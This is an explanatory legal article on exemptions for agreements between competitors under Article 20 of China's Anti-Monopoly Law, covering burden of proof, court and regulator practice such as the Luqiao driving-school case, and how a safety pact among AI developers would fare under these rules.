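# Exemption grounds for agreements between competitors under Article 20 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, and how an AI safety pact would fare

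## What the law forbids competitors to agree, and the exemption clause

Article 20 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law (AML) allows certain agreements between firms even though they restrict competition. The AML is China's general competition statute, covering restrictive agreements, abuse of a dominant market position, and mergers. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted it in August 2007. It took effect in 2008 and was last amended in June 2022. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its provincial counterparts enforce the law, and anyone who suffers loss from a breach can also sue in the civil courts.

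The exemption clause matters to AI developers because a safety pact among competing developers is an agreement between competitors, whatever its motive. In such a pact, developers agree to limit or coordinate their conduct to reduce risks from AI. For example, two firms that promise each other to hold back a model until it passes certain tests each give up some freedom to compete. Whether Chinese law permits this depends first on whether the promise falls under the ban in Article 17 and, if it does, on whether the firms can bring it under Article 20. Foreign developers face the same questions, since the AML also applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market.

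### What counts as a monopoly agreement

The statute's term for a restrictive agreement is "monopoly agreement", even if no monopoly exists or results. Article 16 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2022)* (2022) defines it as any "agreement, decision or other concerted practice which eliminates or restricts competition".

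The law covers more than signed contracts. Under SAMR's *禁止垄断协议规定* (Provisions on Prohibiting Monopoly Agreements, 2023), an agreement or decision may be written or oral. A "decision" typically comes from a collective body, such as a resolution by the members of a trade association. Firms engage in a concerted practice when they coordinate their behavior in substance without an explicit agreement or decision. To establish one, the authority considers whether the firms behaved alike, whether they communicated their intentions or exchanged information, whether they can reasonably explain the similarity, and how the market was structured and changing at the time. Two petrol stations that raise prices on the same morning because crude oil went up have an explanation, but it is less credible if their owners had dinner together the night before.

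Article 17 covers horizontal agreements, which are between competitors, and Article 18 covers vertical agreements, which are between firms at different stages of supply, such as a maker and its dealer. Under the Provisions, competitors include firms that already compete in the same relevant market (the range of products and the area within which firms compete) and firms that might enter it. A company with nothing on sale yet can therefore be a party to a horizontal agreement.

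### The five named kinds and the catch-all

Article 17 names five kinds of horizontal agreement that competitors may not make and adds an open category. The first is an agreement to fix or change prices, such as two driving schools in one town agreeing on a minimum fee. The Provisions extend the ban to profit levels, discounts, handling fees, and any standard formula or algorithm for working out a price, so the schools also may not agree on how to calculate their fees, even if they leave the amount open.

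The second kind of prohibited agreement limits output or sales. Examples include brick kilns agreeing to shut down every other week, and manufacturers agreeing to stop producing a particular model or to cap how many units they release to the market.

The third kind of forbidden agreement is one to divide markets. Two lift-repair companies, for example, might agree that one serves the north bank of a river and the other the south. The ban also covers agreements to divide customers, market shares, types of goods, or the times when each firm sells, and the Provisions apply the same rule to data, technology and services.

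The fourth kind restricts new technology or new products. A city's taxi companies would restrict the purchase of new equipment if they agreed not to buy electric cars, and washing-machine makers would restrict the development of a new product if they agreed not to develop a quieter motor. SAMR's rules also list limits on investment and research, and joint refusals to use a new technology that already exists.

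The last named kind is the joint boycott. For example, the restaurants on a street might agree to stop buying from one wholesaler, or the wholesalers might agree to stop supplying one restaurant. Competitors also engage in a boycott when they jointly forbid another firm to deal with their rivals.

Price fixing and market division feature prominently in the courts' model cases. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court published a set that included horizontal agreements of both types. 环球网 (Huanqiu, 2025) reported that the trades involved included cement, concrete, camphor for medicines and formaldehyde.

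The sixth category, the catch-all, covers any other agreement that the enforcement authority determines to be a monopoly agreement. For example, an agreement among a town's opticians not to advertise fits none of the five named categories neatly, but it may well keep customers from finding the cheaper shop. Under Article 16 of the Provisions, such an agreement is unlawful if evidence proves that it eliminates or restricts competition. SAMR itself makes this finding. It must consider, among other things, the parties' market shares and control of the market, and the agreement's effects on price, quantity, quality, market entry, technical progress, consumers and other firms.

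The authority does not need this evidence for the five named kinds of agreement. Slaughter and May's *Competition law in China* (2026) calls them "illegal per se", meaning that the fact of the agreement is enough. The usual justification in competition law is that agreements to fix prices or divide territory harm buyers so regularly, and so rarely do anything else, that measuring the harm in each case would mostly delay the same conclusion. An advertising ban or an exchange of technical information may or may not harm buyers, so its effects need to be examined. The wording of the statute also supports treating the five kinds as illegal per se. Article 18 lets a manufacturer that fixes its dealers' resale prices escape the ban by proving that the agreement has no anti-competitive effect, but Article 17 does not give competitors this defence.

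"Per se" is a slightly misleading label for Chinese law. In American antitrust law, where the phrase comes from, a per se offence cannot be justified. But Article 20 can exempt an agreement from any of Article 17's prohibitions, so even a price cartel can at least argue for an exemption.

SAMR also treats the five kinds of agreement somewhat differently. A firm under investigation can normally offer commitments and ask the authority to suspend the case. The Provisions bar the authority from accepting that request for price, output and market-division agreements, but not for joint boycotts or agreements restricting new technology. This option is limited, because the authority may not suspend any case once it has verified the facts and concluded that a monopoly agreement exists.

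### The seven exemption grounds

Under Article 20 the ban does not apply where the firms can prove that their agreement falls under one of seven exemption grounds. In plain words, the agreement must:

1. improve technology, or serve the research and development of new products;
2. raise product quality, cut costs or increase efficiency, by unifying specifications and standards or by having each firm specialise in part of the work;
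3. make small and medium-sized firms more efficient or more competitive;
4. serve the public interest, for example in saving energy, protecting the environment or relieving disasters;
5. ease a serious fall in sales or obvious overproduction during an economic recession;
6. protect legitimate interests in foreign trade or in economic cooperation with foreign partners; or
7. fall under some other case for which a law or the State Council, China's central government, provides.

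Firms that rely on any of grounds 1 to 5 must also prove that the agreement does not severely restrict competition in the relevant market and that consumers can share the benefits it produces. The translation quoted above uses "substantially restrict" and "benefit consumers". Dentons' *Contrast Table Of Anti-Monopoly Law Of The People's Republic Of China* (2022) uses "seriously restrict" and refers to consumers sharing the resulting benefits, which is closer to the Chinese. The wording on restriction matters in practice because an agreement can restrict competition substantially without restricting it severely.

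The statute expressly ties these two conditions to grounds 1 to 5, so they do not apply to grounds 6 and 7. Exporters relying on ground 6, for example, need not show that any consumer gains. A plausible reason is that foreign buyers bear most of the cost of an export cartel, and that under ground 7 the legislature or the State Council has already weighed the harms and benefits. Summaries often blur this distinction. Slaughter and May, for instance, say firms must always show a qualifying purpose, no substantial restriction of competition and a fair share of the benefits for consumers, and they include international trade among the qualifying purposes. Developers relying on the grounds closest to safety cooperation, which are technological improvement, unified standards and the public interest, would have to meet both conditions.

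Article 20 can also exempt those who are not parties to the agreement from Article 19, which forbids anyone to organise a monopoly agreement among others or to give them substantive help in concluding one. It does not mention Article 21, which forbids trade associations to organise their members into the practices that the chapter prohibits. This omission is probably harmless, because if Article 20 exempts the members' agreement, the chapter no longer prohibits it and the association has organised nothing unlawful. But the law does not say this explicitly, and an industry association is an obvious host for a pact among competitors.

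### Old and new article numbers

Anyone who reads older decisions will find the exemption clause under a different number. The amendment that the Standing Committee passed on 24 June 2022, in force since 1 August 2022, moved most of the chapter on agreements, as Dentons' table sets out:

| Subject | Before August 2022 | Since August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a monopoly agreement | Article 13, second paragraph | Article 16 |
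| Ban on horizontal agreements | Article 13, first paragraph | Article 17 |
| Ban on vertical agreements | Article 14 | Article 18 |
| Ban on organising or assisting | none | Article 19 |
| Exemption clause | Article 15 | Article 20 |
| Trade associations | Article 16 | Article 21 |

The seven grounds and the two conditions stayed the same. Only the clause's cross-references changed, including a new one to Article 19. A 2015 ruling on "Article 15" therefore applies the same test that firms face today.

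SAMR also revised its Provisions, through Order No. 111, with effect from 1 February 2026. CMS's *SAMR Issues Amended Provisions Defining Safe Harbour Thresholds* explains that the purpose was to set the market-share thresholds below which the law does not prohibit vertical agreements. The change does not help competitors. The rules described above on concerted practices, the five named kinds and the catch-all are in Articles 5 to 16, before the revised part. *China Specifies Safe Harbor Provision For Certain Vertical Agreements* (Goldstein, 2026) cites Article 17 for the new thresholds and Articles 18 and 19 for the related procedure. In the 2023 version, Article 18 dealt with organisers and Article 19 with exemptions, so the article numbers from the old Article 18 onwards have probably increased by two. The factors for judging an exemption, Article 20 in 2023, would then be in Article 22.

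### Fines, void contracts and damages

When firms conclude and carry out a monopoly agreement, the authority orders them to stop, confiscates their unlawful gains and fines each of them between 1% and 10% of its sales in the previous year. A company with RMB 10 billion in sales that year would be fined at least RMB 100 million, unless it qualifies for a reduction. A company with no sales that year can be fined up to RMB 5 million.

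Signing a prohibited agreement is an offence even if the parties have not carried it out, and the fine can reach RMB 3 million (about USD 438,000). Before the 2022 amendment the limit was RMB 500,000, according to 湖南日报 (Hunan Daily, 2022). The amendment also introduced fines of up to RMB 1 million each for a firm's legal representative, principal managers and directly responsible staff, if they bear personal responsibility for the agreement. Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (Year of the Snake in Review, 2026) lists rising personal liability in such cases among the main enforcement trends of the past year. Organisers and helpers face the same fines as the parties, and a trade association that organises an agreement can be fined up to RMB 3 million and, in serious cases, lose its registration.

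For violations that are especially serious in their circumstances, impact and consequences, SAMR can multiply the fine by two to five, which raises the 10% maximum to as much as 50% of a year's sales. Actual penalties have been far smaller. China's authorities concluded 22 market monopoly cases in 2025 with combined penalties of RMB 653 million, according to MLex's *China antitrust penalties total $94.7m in 2025*. That averages roughly RMB 30 million a case.

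The law also gives each party a reason to report the others. Under the Provisions, the first firm to report an agreement and hand over important evidence can escape punishment or have it reduced by at least 80%. The second can receive a reduction of 30% to 50%, and the third can receive 20% to 30%.

A prohibited agreement also has civil consequences. Under China's Civil Code, a contract that breaches a mandatory rule of law is generally void, so a firm that keeps its side of a prohibited pact cannot count on a court to enforce it against the others. Suing may also lead to an investigation. One of the model cases that 最高人民法院 (the Supreme People's Court, 2026) published in September 2026 began as a contract dispute between vehicle-inspection companies. The court hearing it recognised a possible monopoly agreement, transferred the case to a court with jurisdiction over such matters, and referred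 the lead for administrative investigation.

Customers and other victims can claim damages, and the courts have made this easier. The ruling in the concrete case, one of the 2025 model cases, clarified when a court may presume that a horizontal agreement caused the claimant a loss and how to calculate that loss. Huanqiu noted that this lightens the claimant's burden of proof.

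## Who must prove an exemption, and what must be shown

Under both Article 20 and SAMR's Provisions, firms that want an exemption must prove that they qualify. Neither SAMR nor a claimant in court has to show that the agreement fails the test. If the evidence leaves a required point unsettled, the firms lose on that point.

One reason for this rule is that the firms hold the evidence of why they made the agreement, what else they considered and how it affected their costs. In *无边光景一时新*, a commentary for the law firm Guantao, Sun Shaosong and Guan Yue cite a Supreme People's Court judge who said that in monopoly cases in general, defendants hold most of the evidence, so claimants who must prove everything will lose most of the time.

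The Supreme People's Court's earlier rules gave no guidance on the claimant's burden when a defendant raised the exemption clause, according to an article on the legal platform Mondaq. Li Guohai (2014) argued in *论反垄断法民事诉讼证明责任的分配* (On the Allocation of the Burden of Proof in Civil Antitrust Litigation) that claimants should offer prima facie evidence of a violation and defendants should prove their defences. The Court has since largely taken this approach to agreements between competitors in its *关于审理垄断民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的解释* (the 2024 Judicial Interpretation), which has bound courts in civil monopoly cases since 1 July 2024.

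In a lawsuit over such an agreement, the claimant must now begin by proving that the agreement exists. If it is one of the five named kinds, such as price fixing, the claimant need not offer evidence on the relevant market. If the defendants then claim an exemption, they have to define that market themselves, because they can hardly show otherwise that competition in it is not severely restricted.

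### The four facts a court requires

Under Article 27 of the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, a defendant who relies on any of grounds 1 to 5 must provide evidence that:

1. the agreement can achieve the relevant purpose or effect;
2. the agreement is necessary to achieve it;
3. the agreement will not severely restrict competition in the relevant market; and
4. consumers can share the resulting benefits.

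The defendant must prove all four conditions. The statute sets out the conditions on competition and consumers. Ability and necessity are the court's interpretation of what an agreement must show to fall under a ground at all.

The agreement must be able to achieve its purpose, so firms can fail this requirement even if they are sincere. Suppose the dry cleaners in a town agree to close on Sundays to save energy. If they run the same loads on Saturday instead, the agreement saves nothing, even if they meant it to. The wording is forward-looking, which helps firms whose agreement is too new to have produced results, but they would still need evidence, such as measurements from a trial.

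Courts have good reason not to accept a stated purpose on its own, because any cartel can put quality or safety in the preamble of its agreement. Jiang Shan observes in *论协议型企业联营的反垄断规制* that hard-core cartels often disguise themselves as contractual joint operations between firms. In a case on driving schools, one of the Supreme People's Court's *Ten Model Cases of the People's Courts' Assistance* (2022), the court required "sufficient evidence" for an exemption and refused to presume one from general speculation.

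The 2024 Judicial Interpretation also gives some guidance on evidence. Either side can ask the court to hear one or two specialists, or to have an outside body carry out a market survey or economic analysis. A party can also commission its own analysis, but the court will not accept it if it lacks reliable data or a reliable method, or if the other side successfully rebuts it. The most useful evidence of necessity is probably a record, made at the time, of the alternatives the firms considered and why they rejected them.

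Article 27 does not cover ground 6 (foreign trade) or ground 7 (other cases provided for by law or the State Council). A defendant relying on either ground must still prove that the agreement falls under it, but the court has not listed the facts the defendant must show.

### SAMR's factors

SAMR and its provincial counterparts approach the question differently. Under the Provisions, when they decide whether an agreement falls under an exemption ground, they must consider:

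- the specific form in which the agreement achieves the stated purpose, and its effects;
- the causal link between the agreement and that result;
- whether the agreement is a necessary condition for the result; and
- any other factor that can show that the agreement falls under the ground.

These factors, in Article 20 of the 2023 text, presumably still apply under a new number.

Causal link and necessity are separate questions, because an agreement can cause a benefit without being necessary for it. Suppose several paint makers agree to stop using a solvent, and emissions fall. If the government banned the solvent in the same month, emissions would have fallen anyway, so the agreement did not cause the improvement. Without a ban, the agreement may well have caused it, but it was not necessary if each maker would have dropped the solvent once a cheaper substitute came on sale, or if a looser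 arrangement would have worked as well.

The main difference from the court's test is that SAMR must consider necessity, but the Provisions do not make it a precondition. If the paint makers have excellent evidence that their agreement cut emissions but only weak evidence that nothing milder would have worked, SAMR could still exempt them. A court applying Article 27 in a customer's lawsuit could not, because one of the four required facts would be unproven.

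A SAMR decision also carries more weight in court when it goes against the firms. Once a decision finding a violation is final, a claimant can rely on the basic facts it established without proving them again, unless the defendant has evidence strong enough to overturn them. The 2024 Judicial Interpretation gives no similar weight to a decision granting an exemption.

The two tests may differ less in practice than in wording. 汉坤 (the law firm Han Kun), in *反垄断领域 2022 年度盘点（下）* (2022), describes how Beijing's market regulator refused an exemption to an English-teaching franchisor that fixed its franchisees' course prices. One reason was that the company had not proved that the price limits were necessary for a uniform business model and brand. The agreement was vertical, and the decision predates the 2023 Provisions. But the regulator evidently expected proof of necessity even though the company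 was relying on ground 7, which Article 27 does not cover. Han Kun concluded that individual exemptions remain hard to prove.

If SAMR accepts an exemption, it ends the investigation with a written decision that describes the agreement and gives the reasons. It must investigate again if circumstances change so much that the agreement no longer qualifies, so the firms should keep their evidence up to date. If SAMR intends to impose a fine instead, it must first tell the firms the facts and reasons for it and review the evidence they offer in reply. The penalty decision must state whether SAMR accepted their arguments, and why. This at least gives firms with a serious exemption claim a reasoned answer, which they can challenge in court.

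### Necessity in practice: two agreements on fire hoses

Suppose four companies make most of the fire hoses sold in a province and want to develop a hose that does not crack in frost. They agree on a minimum price for their existing hoses for two years and put the extra income into a joint laboratory, which succeeds in developing the new hose.

This agreement's purpose falls under ground 1 (technological improvement). The agreement achieved that purpose, and there is a causal link because the higher prices funded the research. But each company could have paid a share of the laboratory's budget in proportion to its sales while all four kept competing on price. That would have produced the same hose with less harm to buyers. Because the minimum price was not necessary, the exemption fails under Article 27, regardless of the hose's quality.

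The companies might reply that they could not have raised the money any other way. They would have to prove this, perhaps with their accounts and the banks' refusals to lend. Even then, they would find it hard to explain why buyers of old hoses should finance the new hose.

Now suppose the same four companies each use a different coupling, so crews from neighbouring towns cannot join their hoses at a large fire. The companies agree to all fit one common coupling from a certain date and stop making the old ones. This also falls under the ban, as an agreement to limit output.

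Here the milder options do not work. The companies tried a voluntary recommendation, but one of them ignored it, and crews still arrived with hoses that did not fit. They also tested adapters, which leaked under pressure. Hoses from different makers fit together only if the makers use the same coupling, so the purpose is hard to achieve without the restriction. The records of the failed recommendation and the adapter tests give the companies a good case on necessity, but they must still prove the other three facts.

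That case covers only the coupling. If the agreement also set the coupling's price, or barred the companies from improving the rest of the hose, the same evidence would not justify those terms. Jiang Shan recommends separating the main restriction in a joint operation from merely ancillary ones, which is also useful when drafting such an agreement.

It is unclear how hard firms must look for alternatives, because neither the Provisions nor Article 27 defines necessity. A literal reading could rule out an exemption for almost any agreement, since a determined opponent can usually think of another way to achieve the same goal. For example, the province's fire brigades could all buy from one maker. A more workable reading would compare the agreement only with options the firms could realistically have used, but neither text requires a court or SAMR to read it this way.

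### Comparison with EU law

The court's four facts closely resemble the conditions in Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the exemption clause in EU competition law. Under that clause, too, the firms carry the burden of proof.

| | AML Article 20 | SAMR's Provisions | Article 27, in court | EU Article 101(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | One of seven listed grounds | Form, effect and causal link are factors | Agreement can achieve the purpose | Better production or distribution, or technical or economic progress |
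| Necessity | Not mentioned | A factor | A fact to be proved | Restrictions must be indispensable |
| Competition | No severe restriction (grounds 1 to 5) | As in the statute | A fact to be proved | No possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products |
| Consumers | Able to share the benefits (grounds 1 to 5) | Gains in price, quality, variety and the like | A fact to be proved | A fair share of the benefit |

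The EU treaty applies its necessity condition to individual restrictions, so a firm must justify each one. Article 27 refers to the agreement as a whole, so a Chinese court could deny the whole agreement an exemption because of one unnecessary clause, or could overlook that clause because the agreement as a whole was needed. Firms would be wise to justify each clause separately.

The EU clause describes benefits in economic terms, while the Chinese list also includes public-interest aims such as environmental protection. Whether such benefits count in Europe is disputed. Brook's *Struggling with Article 101(3) TFEU* analysed a large database of cases and found that the European Commission, the EU courts and five national authorities had interpreted the clause very differently. Its main example is which types of benefit they accepted. Chinese firms can therefore borrow the structure of the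 EU analysis but should be careful about citing its results.

Jiao Haitao (2023), in an article on safe harbours (*垄断协议“安全港”制度的性质定位与规范修复*), describes EU analysis as having two stages, which assess an agreement's negative effects and then its positive effects. China has the second stage in Article 20, but largely skips the first for the five named kinds of horizontal agreement. Competitors who make one of these agreements therefore have to rely on the exemption clause to get its benefits considered at all. EU law has a similar shortcut for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

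Bailey explains in *Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003* that for over 40 years European firms could notify an agreement to the Commission for authorisation. Since May 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement complies.

### Should necessity be read into the statute?

The first argument against requiring restrictions to be indispensable is the text of Article 20, which attaches only two conditions to grounds 1 to 5. The natural inference is that the legislature did not want a third. It could have copied the EU clause, which expressly requires indispensability, or added the requirement in the 2022 amendment, but it did neither.

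Article 27 also seems open to the objection that the Supreme People's Court overstepped its power to interpret the law, because a firm can now satisfy every express condition in the statute and still lose. Jin Shanming's *反垄断司法解释的范式与路径*, written before the 2024 text, made this criticism of the court's antitrust interpretations, calling them legislation in disguise.

There is also a textual argument for the other side, but it is not very convincing. Most of the grounds describe agreements made *for* a purpose, such as improving technology, so a restriction the purpose does not need is arguably not for that purpose. But a restriction can serve a purpose without being necessary for it, as the minimum price for fire hoses did when it paid for the laboratory.

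A better argument for requiring necessity is that the clause could otherwise exempt unnecessary price fixing. Suppose the four hose makers together had only a fifth of the market. Their minimum price might not severely restrict competition, since buyers could go elsewhere, and consumers would benefit from the frost-proof hose. The companies would meet both of the statute's conditions even though they had no good reason to fix prices. Only a necessity requirement reliably excludes such agreements. Despite the criticism, Jin also accepts that the AML is drafted so briefly that it needs interpretation to work.

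The second argument seems stronger than the textual objection, since the legislature probably did not mean to exempt price fixing that serves no purpose. In court, the debate is mostly settled because the 2024 Judicial Interpretation binds judges. The debate matters more before SAMR, where firms can still argue that weak evidence of necessity should not defeat an exemption claim, since the statute does not mention necessity.

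The drafting history suggests that the court chose necessity deliberately. Its consultation draft of November 2022 already contained the same four facts, with necessity listed before ability. The final text reversed their order, which has no legal effect because a defendant must prove both. For vertical agreements, the draft allowed judges to count benefits such as better service or more innovation when assessing an agreement's effects, and the final text added that the agreement must be necessary to achieve them.

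Two other changes help defendants. First, the final text expressly allows them to invoke Article 20 in disputes over settlements in which a drug-patent holder compensates a generic manufacturer for staying out of the market or not challenging the patent. The draft did not mention Article 20 in that context. Second, under the draft, claimants would not have had to prove the monopolistic conduct once SAMR's decision was final. The final text excuses them only from proving the basic facts, which appears to leave a defendant free to argue in court for an exemption that SAMR has refused.

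## How courts and regulators have ruled on exemption claims

Few firms are known to have relied on the exemption clause, and none seems to have kept an exemption for long. In the leading case, a lower court exempted part of an agreement between driving schools in Zhejiang province, but the Supreme People's Court overturned the exemption on 22 December 2021 because the schools had not proved that they qualified. The clause was then numbered Article 15.

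### The driving schools of Luqiao

Fifteen driving schools in Luqiao, a district of Taizhou, signed a joint-operation agreement and a "self-discipline" pact. According to the Supreme People's Court's summary, they agreed to fix the price of driving lessons and to restrict training cars and instructors from moving between schools. They also agreed to fund a joint company, Zhedong, which charged RMB 850 to handle at one site the tasks each school had handled itself, such as registration, medical checks and issuing cards. Article 3 of the agreement set out the company's capital and shareholdings.

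Some of this looks harmless, since learners save time by registering, seeing the doctor and collecting a card in one building, and the fifteen schools probably do not need separate registration desks. But the schools had also stopped competing on the price of lessons, and an instructor unhappy with the pay at one school could not easily move to another.

About six months after Zhedong was set up, two of the schools, Jili and Chengrong, left the arrangement. Although they had signed the agreement, they were able to sue the other thirteen in the Ningbo Intermediate People's Court, and they asked it to declare both documents void, as Qian Yan reported in *China Trade News* (2022).

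According to Zhang Ying, a lawyer whom Qian interviewed, the thirteen remaining schools said they wanted to clean up a disorderly market, end "vicious competition" and make it easier for learners to register. They also said the agreement cut costs, raised efficiency, helped small and medium-sized firms and protected consumers.

The points about costs and small firms match grounds 2 and 3 of Article 20, but ending "vicious competition" matches none of the seven grounds. Sellers often use the phrase for prices lower than they would like, and the ban on price fixing exists mainly to protect buyers' access to such prices.

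### What the two courts decided

The Ningbo court found that the schools had fixed prices, limited sales and divided the market, and it declared void the clauses that did so. But it let the shareholding clause and the RMB 850 fee stand. It reasoned that the exemption could cover both because a single company handling scattered services can improve quality, cut costs and increase efficiency, and because the fee was not improper.

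Jili and others appealed that part of the judgment. The Supreme People's Court found that general reasoning of this kind was not the "sufficient evidence" that an exemption requires. In its digest of the year's rulings, which Qian quotes, the court added that the evidence must show "concrete and real" effects.

MLex's *Driving schools' arguments for competition-law exemptions are rejected by China's Supreme Court* (2022) reports that the schools failed to prove the law's three criteria. These are presumably a listed ground and the two conditions on competition and consumers. The published accounts give little reasoning on each one separately:

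| Requirement | Ningbo court | Supreme People's Court |
|---|---|---|
| A listed ground | Accepted for the joint services, on general reasoning | Not proved |
| No severe restriction of competition | No finding reported | Not proved |
| Consumers share the benefits | No finding reported, except that the fee was "not improper" | Not proved |

The lower court erred by treating the savings that shared offices often produce as proof that this arrangement had saved money, though its reasoning was plausible as economics. It also seems to have accepted the exemption on the likely benefit alone, although the statute also requires proof about the effects on competition and consumers.

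The schools could have collected better evidence. If their accounts had shown that registration, medical checks and cards used to cost them RMB 700 per learner, and that Zhedong did the same work for RMB 500, that would have been concrete evidence of a saving. It would not have shown that learners benefited, because Zhedong charged them RMB 850. The schools would also have needed to show, for example, that learners used to pay RMB 1,000 for the same services. They would still have had to prove that competition among driving schools in the area remained strong enough, which is difficult for fifteen schools that have agreed on the price of lessons.

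Neither court is reported to have discussed necessity, which became an express requirement in court only with the four-fact test in the 2024 Judicial Interpretation. Under that test, the schools would have had another problem, because they could have shared a registration office without fixing the price of lessons.

What "concrete and real" requires of a new agreement is less clear. Zhedong had been operating for months, so the schools had records they could have used as evidence. A new agreement has no results yet, so it could never qualify if "real" means "already achieved". Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, translates the phrase as "concrete and realistic", a standard that a good trial run or a careful forecast might meet. That reading better fits the forward-looking wording of the 2024 Judicial Interpretation.

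### Why the whole contract fell

The Supreme People's Court declared both documents entirely void. It treated the AML's prohibitions as mandatory rules, so a clause that breaches the ban on horizontal agreements is void. A clause is also void if it helps to carry out the forbidden one, or is so closely tied to it that it has little meaning alone. The court reasoned that leaving these clauses in force would keep the risk of further monopolistic conduct too high.

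This explains why even the shareholding clause failed. Owning part of a company does not normally restrict competition, but the schools had set up Zhedong to collect fees, manage the business and distribute the money among them. A school that receives a share of a common pool has less reason to compete for learners. If the court had struck out only the fixed price, the fifteen schools could still have coordinated through their jointly owned company.

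The ruling therefore makes it risky to put a useful project and a forbidden restriction in the same contract. The court might have upheld a shared registration office if the schools had agreed on it separately, without setting lesson prices, and had let other schools use it. AI developers who want to fund a joint testing laboratory would also be safer using a contract that makes sense without any promise about prices or release dates. A separate contract would not be enough if the laboratory's real purpose was to enforce such a promise, since the court looks at the purpose a clause serves.

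### Other decisions

The other known refusal is the Beijing regulator's decision against the English-teaching franchisor, which concerned a vertical agreement.

Other cases on agreements between competitors add little on exemption. The summaries Huanqiu reprinted of the four horizontal cases among the Supreme People's Court's 2025 model cases do not mention an exemption claim. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) describes a case in which a kindergarten in Jiangxi sued four others for money they had promised it under a market-sharing and pricing agreement. The courts found the agreement unlawful and dismissed the kindergarten's claim. That account does not mention an exemption claim either.

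Two of these cases nevertheless suggest how the Supreme People's Court might treat a poorly supported exemption claim. In the concrete case, the supplier attributed the price increase to non-monopoly factors such as raw material costs. It offered no evidence and did not separate the effect of those costs from the effect of the cartel. The court upheld damages of RMB 467,325, the full increase of RMB 90 per cubic metre on everything the customer bought after the price rose.

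The formaldehyde case involved a reseller and its supplier, who also competed with each other for customers. Their contract required the supplier to stop selling to the reseller's customers. The lower court accepted this as a way of protecting customer information, but the Supreme People's Court found that the clause divided the market and was void. As in Luqiao, the Supreme People's Court looked at what the restriction did rather than the respectable business reason the lower court had accepted.

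The cement makers' association organised discussions about staggering production, which Chinese authorities also use to reduce winter air pollution, so the producers might have had the beginnings of a public-interest argument. But the court found that the association aimed both to stagger production and to maintain the price of cement, and that thirteen producers had repeatedly agreed on price increases. The environmental benefit of idle kilns would hardly have justified those increases.

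Good motives also carry limited weight before a case reaches the exemption clause. In a 2021 judgment on a patent settlement between Huaming and Taipu, two makers of electrical equipment, the Supreme People's Court held that an agreement's background and motives are for reference only when a court decides whether it is a monopoly agreement. The main question is whether the agreement eliminates or restricts competition, according to Fang and Shi in *Latest judicial practice with horizontal monopoly agreements*. They do not report an exemption claim in that case.

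### How many exemptions SAMR has granted

There seems to be no published decision in which SAMR or a provincial authority closed an investigation because an agreement qualified for exemption. The figures for 2023 are clear. In that year the authorities concluded 16 monopoly-agreement cases, and all of them ended in penalties, which came to RMB 294 million in total. These figures come from 国家反垄断局's *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2023)*, the annual enforcement report of SAMR's antitrust bureau. It classifies the cases as follows:

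| Conduct | Cases |
|---|---|
| Competitors fixed prices | 7 |
| Competitors fixed prices and divided markets | 4 |
| Competitors fixed prices and limited quantities | 2 |
| Joint boycott | 1 |
| Market division only | 1 |
| Supplier fixed resale prices (vertical) | 1 |

There were therefore no exemptions in 2023. One year cannot establish the total since 2008, and an earlier exemption may have attracted little attention. Cheng notes in *The Meaning of Restriction of Competition Under the Monopolistic Agreements Provisions* that international attention has mostly gone to China's merger control and abuse-of-dominance cases, and that enforcement against restrictive agreements seems to have been overlooked.

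### Why the record is so thin

The most convincing explanation is that the authorities have mostly pursued plain price cartels. Competitors fixed prices in 13 of the 16 cases in 2023, and the other three involved a boycott, a market division and resale prices. None of the 16 is described as a research project or a technical standard. Jiang Shan describes the horizontal agreements caught so far as mostly explicit, simple and "naked", meaning that they restrict competition without any joint production or sales. Jiang attributes this partly to enforcement being at an early stage and expects firms to develop more complicated agreements.

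Calling an agreement a "self-discipline convention" does not change this. Four driving schools in Dingyuan county, Anhui, met in February 2019 to discuss "industry self-discipline", according to the Anhui regulator's penalty decision. They raised the price of an ordinary car course from about RMB 2,900 to RMB 3,250, agreed which learners each school could enrol, and limited promotional gifts to RMB 50. No exemption ground seems to cover a limit on gifts. In Dayao county, Yunnan, the provincial regulator found that four schools had met four times before signing a self-discipline convention that set uniform fees.

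Some cartels create a joint organisation that could make their members more efficient. In Jiangjin, a district of Chongqing, six motorcycle schools set up a "central school" with unified pricing, fee collection, teaching, exams and spending. News18a, a motoring news site, reports that fees rose from around RMB 200 to RMB 900, then fell significantly after the authorities intervened. Any savings from combining the schools evidently did not reach the learners. Cases like this give regulators good reason to distrust efficiency claims made without figures.

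Even in dangerous trades, the agreements the authorities punished were commercial. In two cases in the 2023 report, explosives associations in Fujian and Hunan organised their members into an agreement on sales between provinces. The members promised to open no new sales points, to sell no more than they had in 2019, and to charge at least RMB 15 for each electronic detonator. A minimum price does not make a detonator safer, though limiting the number of sales points might be defended on safety grounds. 国家反垄断局 does not report that anyone made a safety argument.

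Firms under investigation also have reasons not to claim an exemption. Claiming one normally means defending the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with denying that it existed or apologising for it. In 2019, five driving schools in Xintian county, Hunan, told Hunan's regulator that their uniform fees had broken the AML and asked for lenient treatment. Two years later, four of them argued that there had been no monopoly, that the conduct had been brief and quickly corrected, and that they should not be punished at all. According to the regulator's summary, the schools did not rely on an exemption ground either time.

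Cooperating with the regulator can save a firm a lot of money. In a case against 21 concrete producers in Hangzhou, Zhejiang's regulator fined eleven firms 5% of their annual sales and the other ten only 2%. The ten had actively cooperated, but they had also played a minor part, so cooperation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a firm with a weak exemption claim could reasonably decide to cooperate instead of pursuing the claim.

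Before the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, the Supreme People's Court's rules also let competitors defend an agreement in court by proving that it did not restrict competition, although the statute does not mention this defence for them. A firm that succeeded did not need an exemption ground or proof that consumers benefited. Fang and Shi describe failure to qualify for exemption as the third element of a prohibited agreement, after competition between the parties and an anti-competitive agreement. Because the firms carry the burden of proving an exemption, this element is easily satisfied when none of them claims one.

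Chinese courts have also heard few lawsuits in which a defendant could claim an exemption. They closed 844 civil monopoly cases of all kinds between 2008 and 2020, according to the intellectual property firm Rouse. Chambers counted 28 published civil judgments in 2022. Of these, 22 concerned abuse of dominance and only four concerned horizontal agreements, so a year without an exemption ruling is unsurprising.

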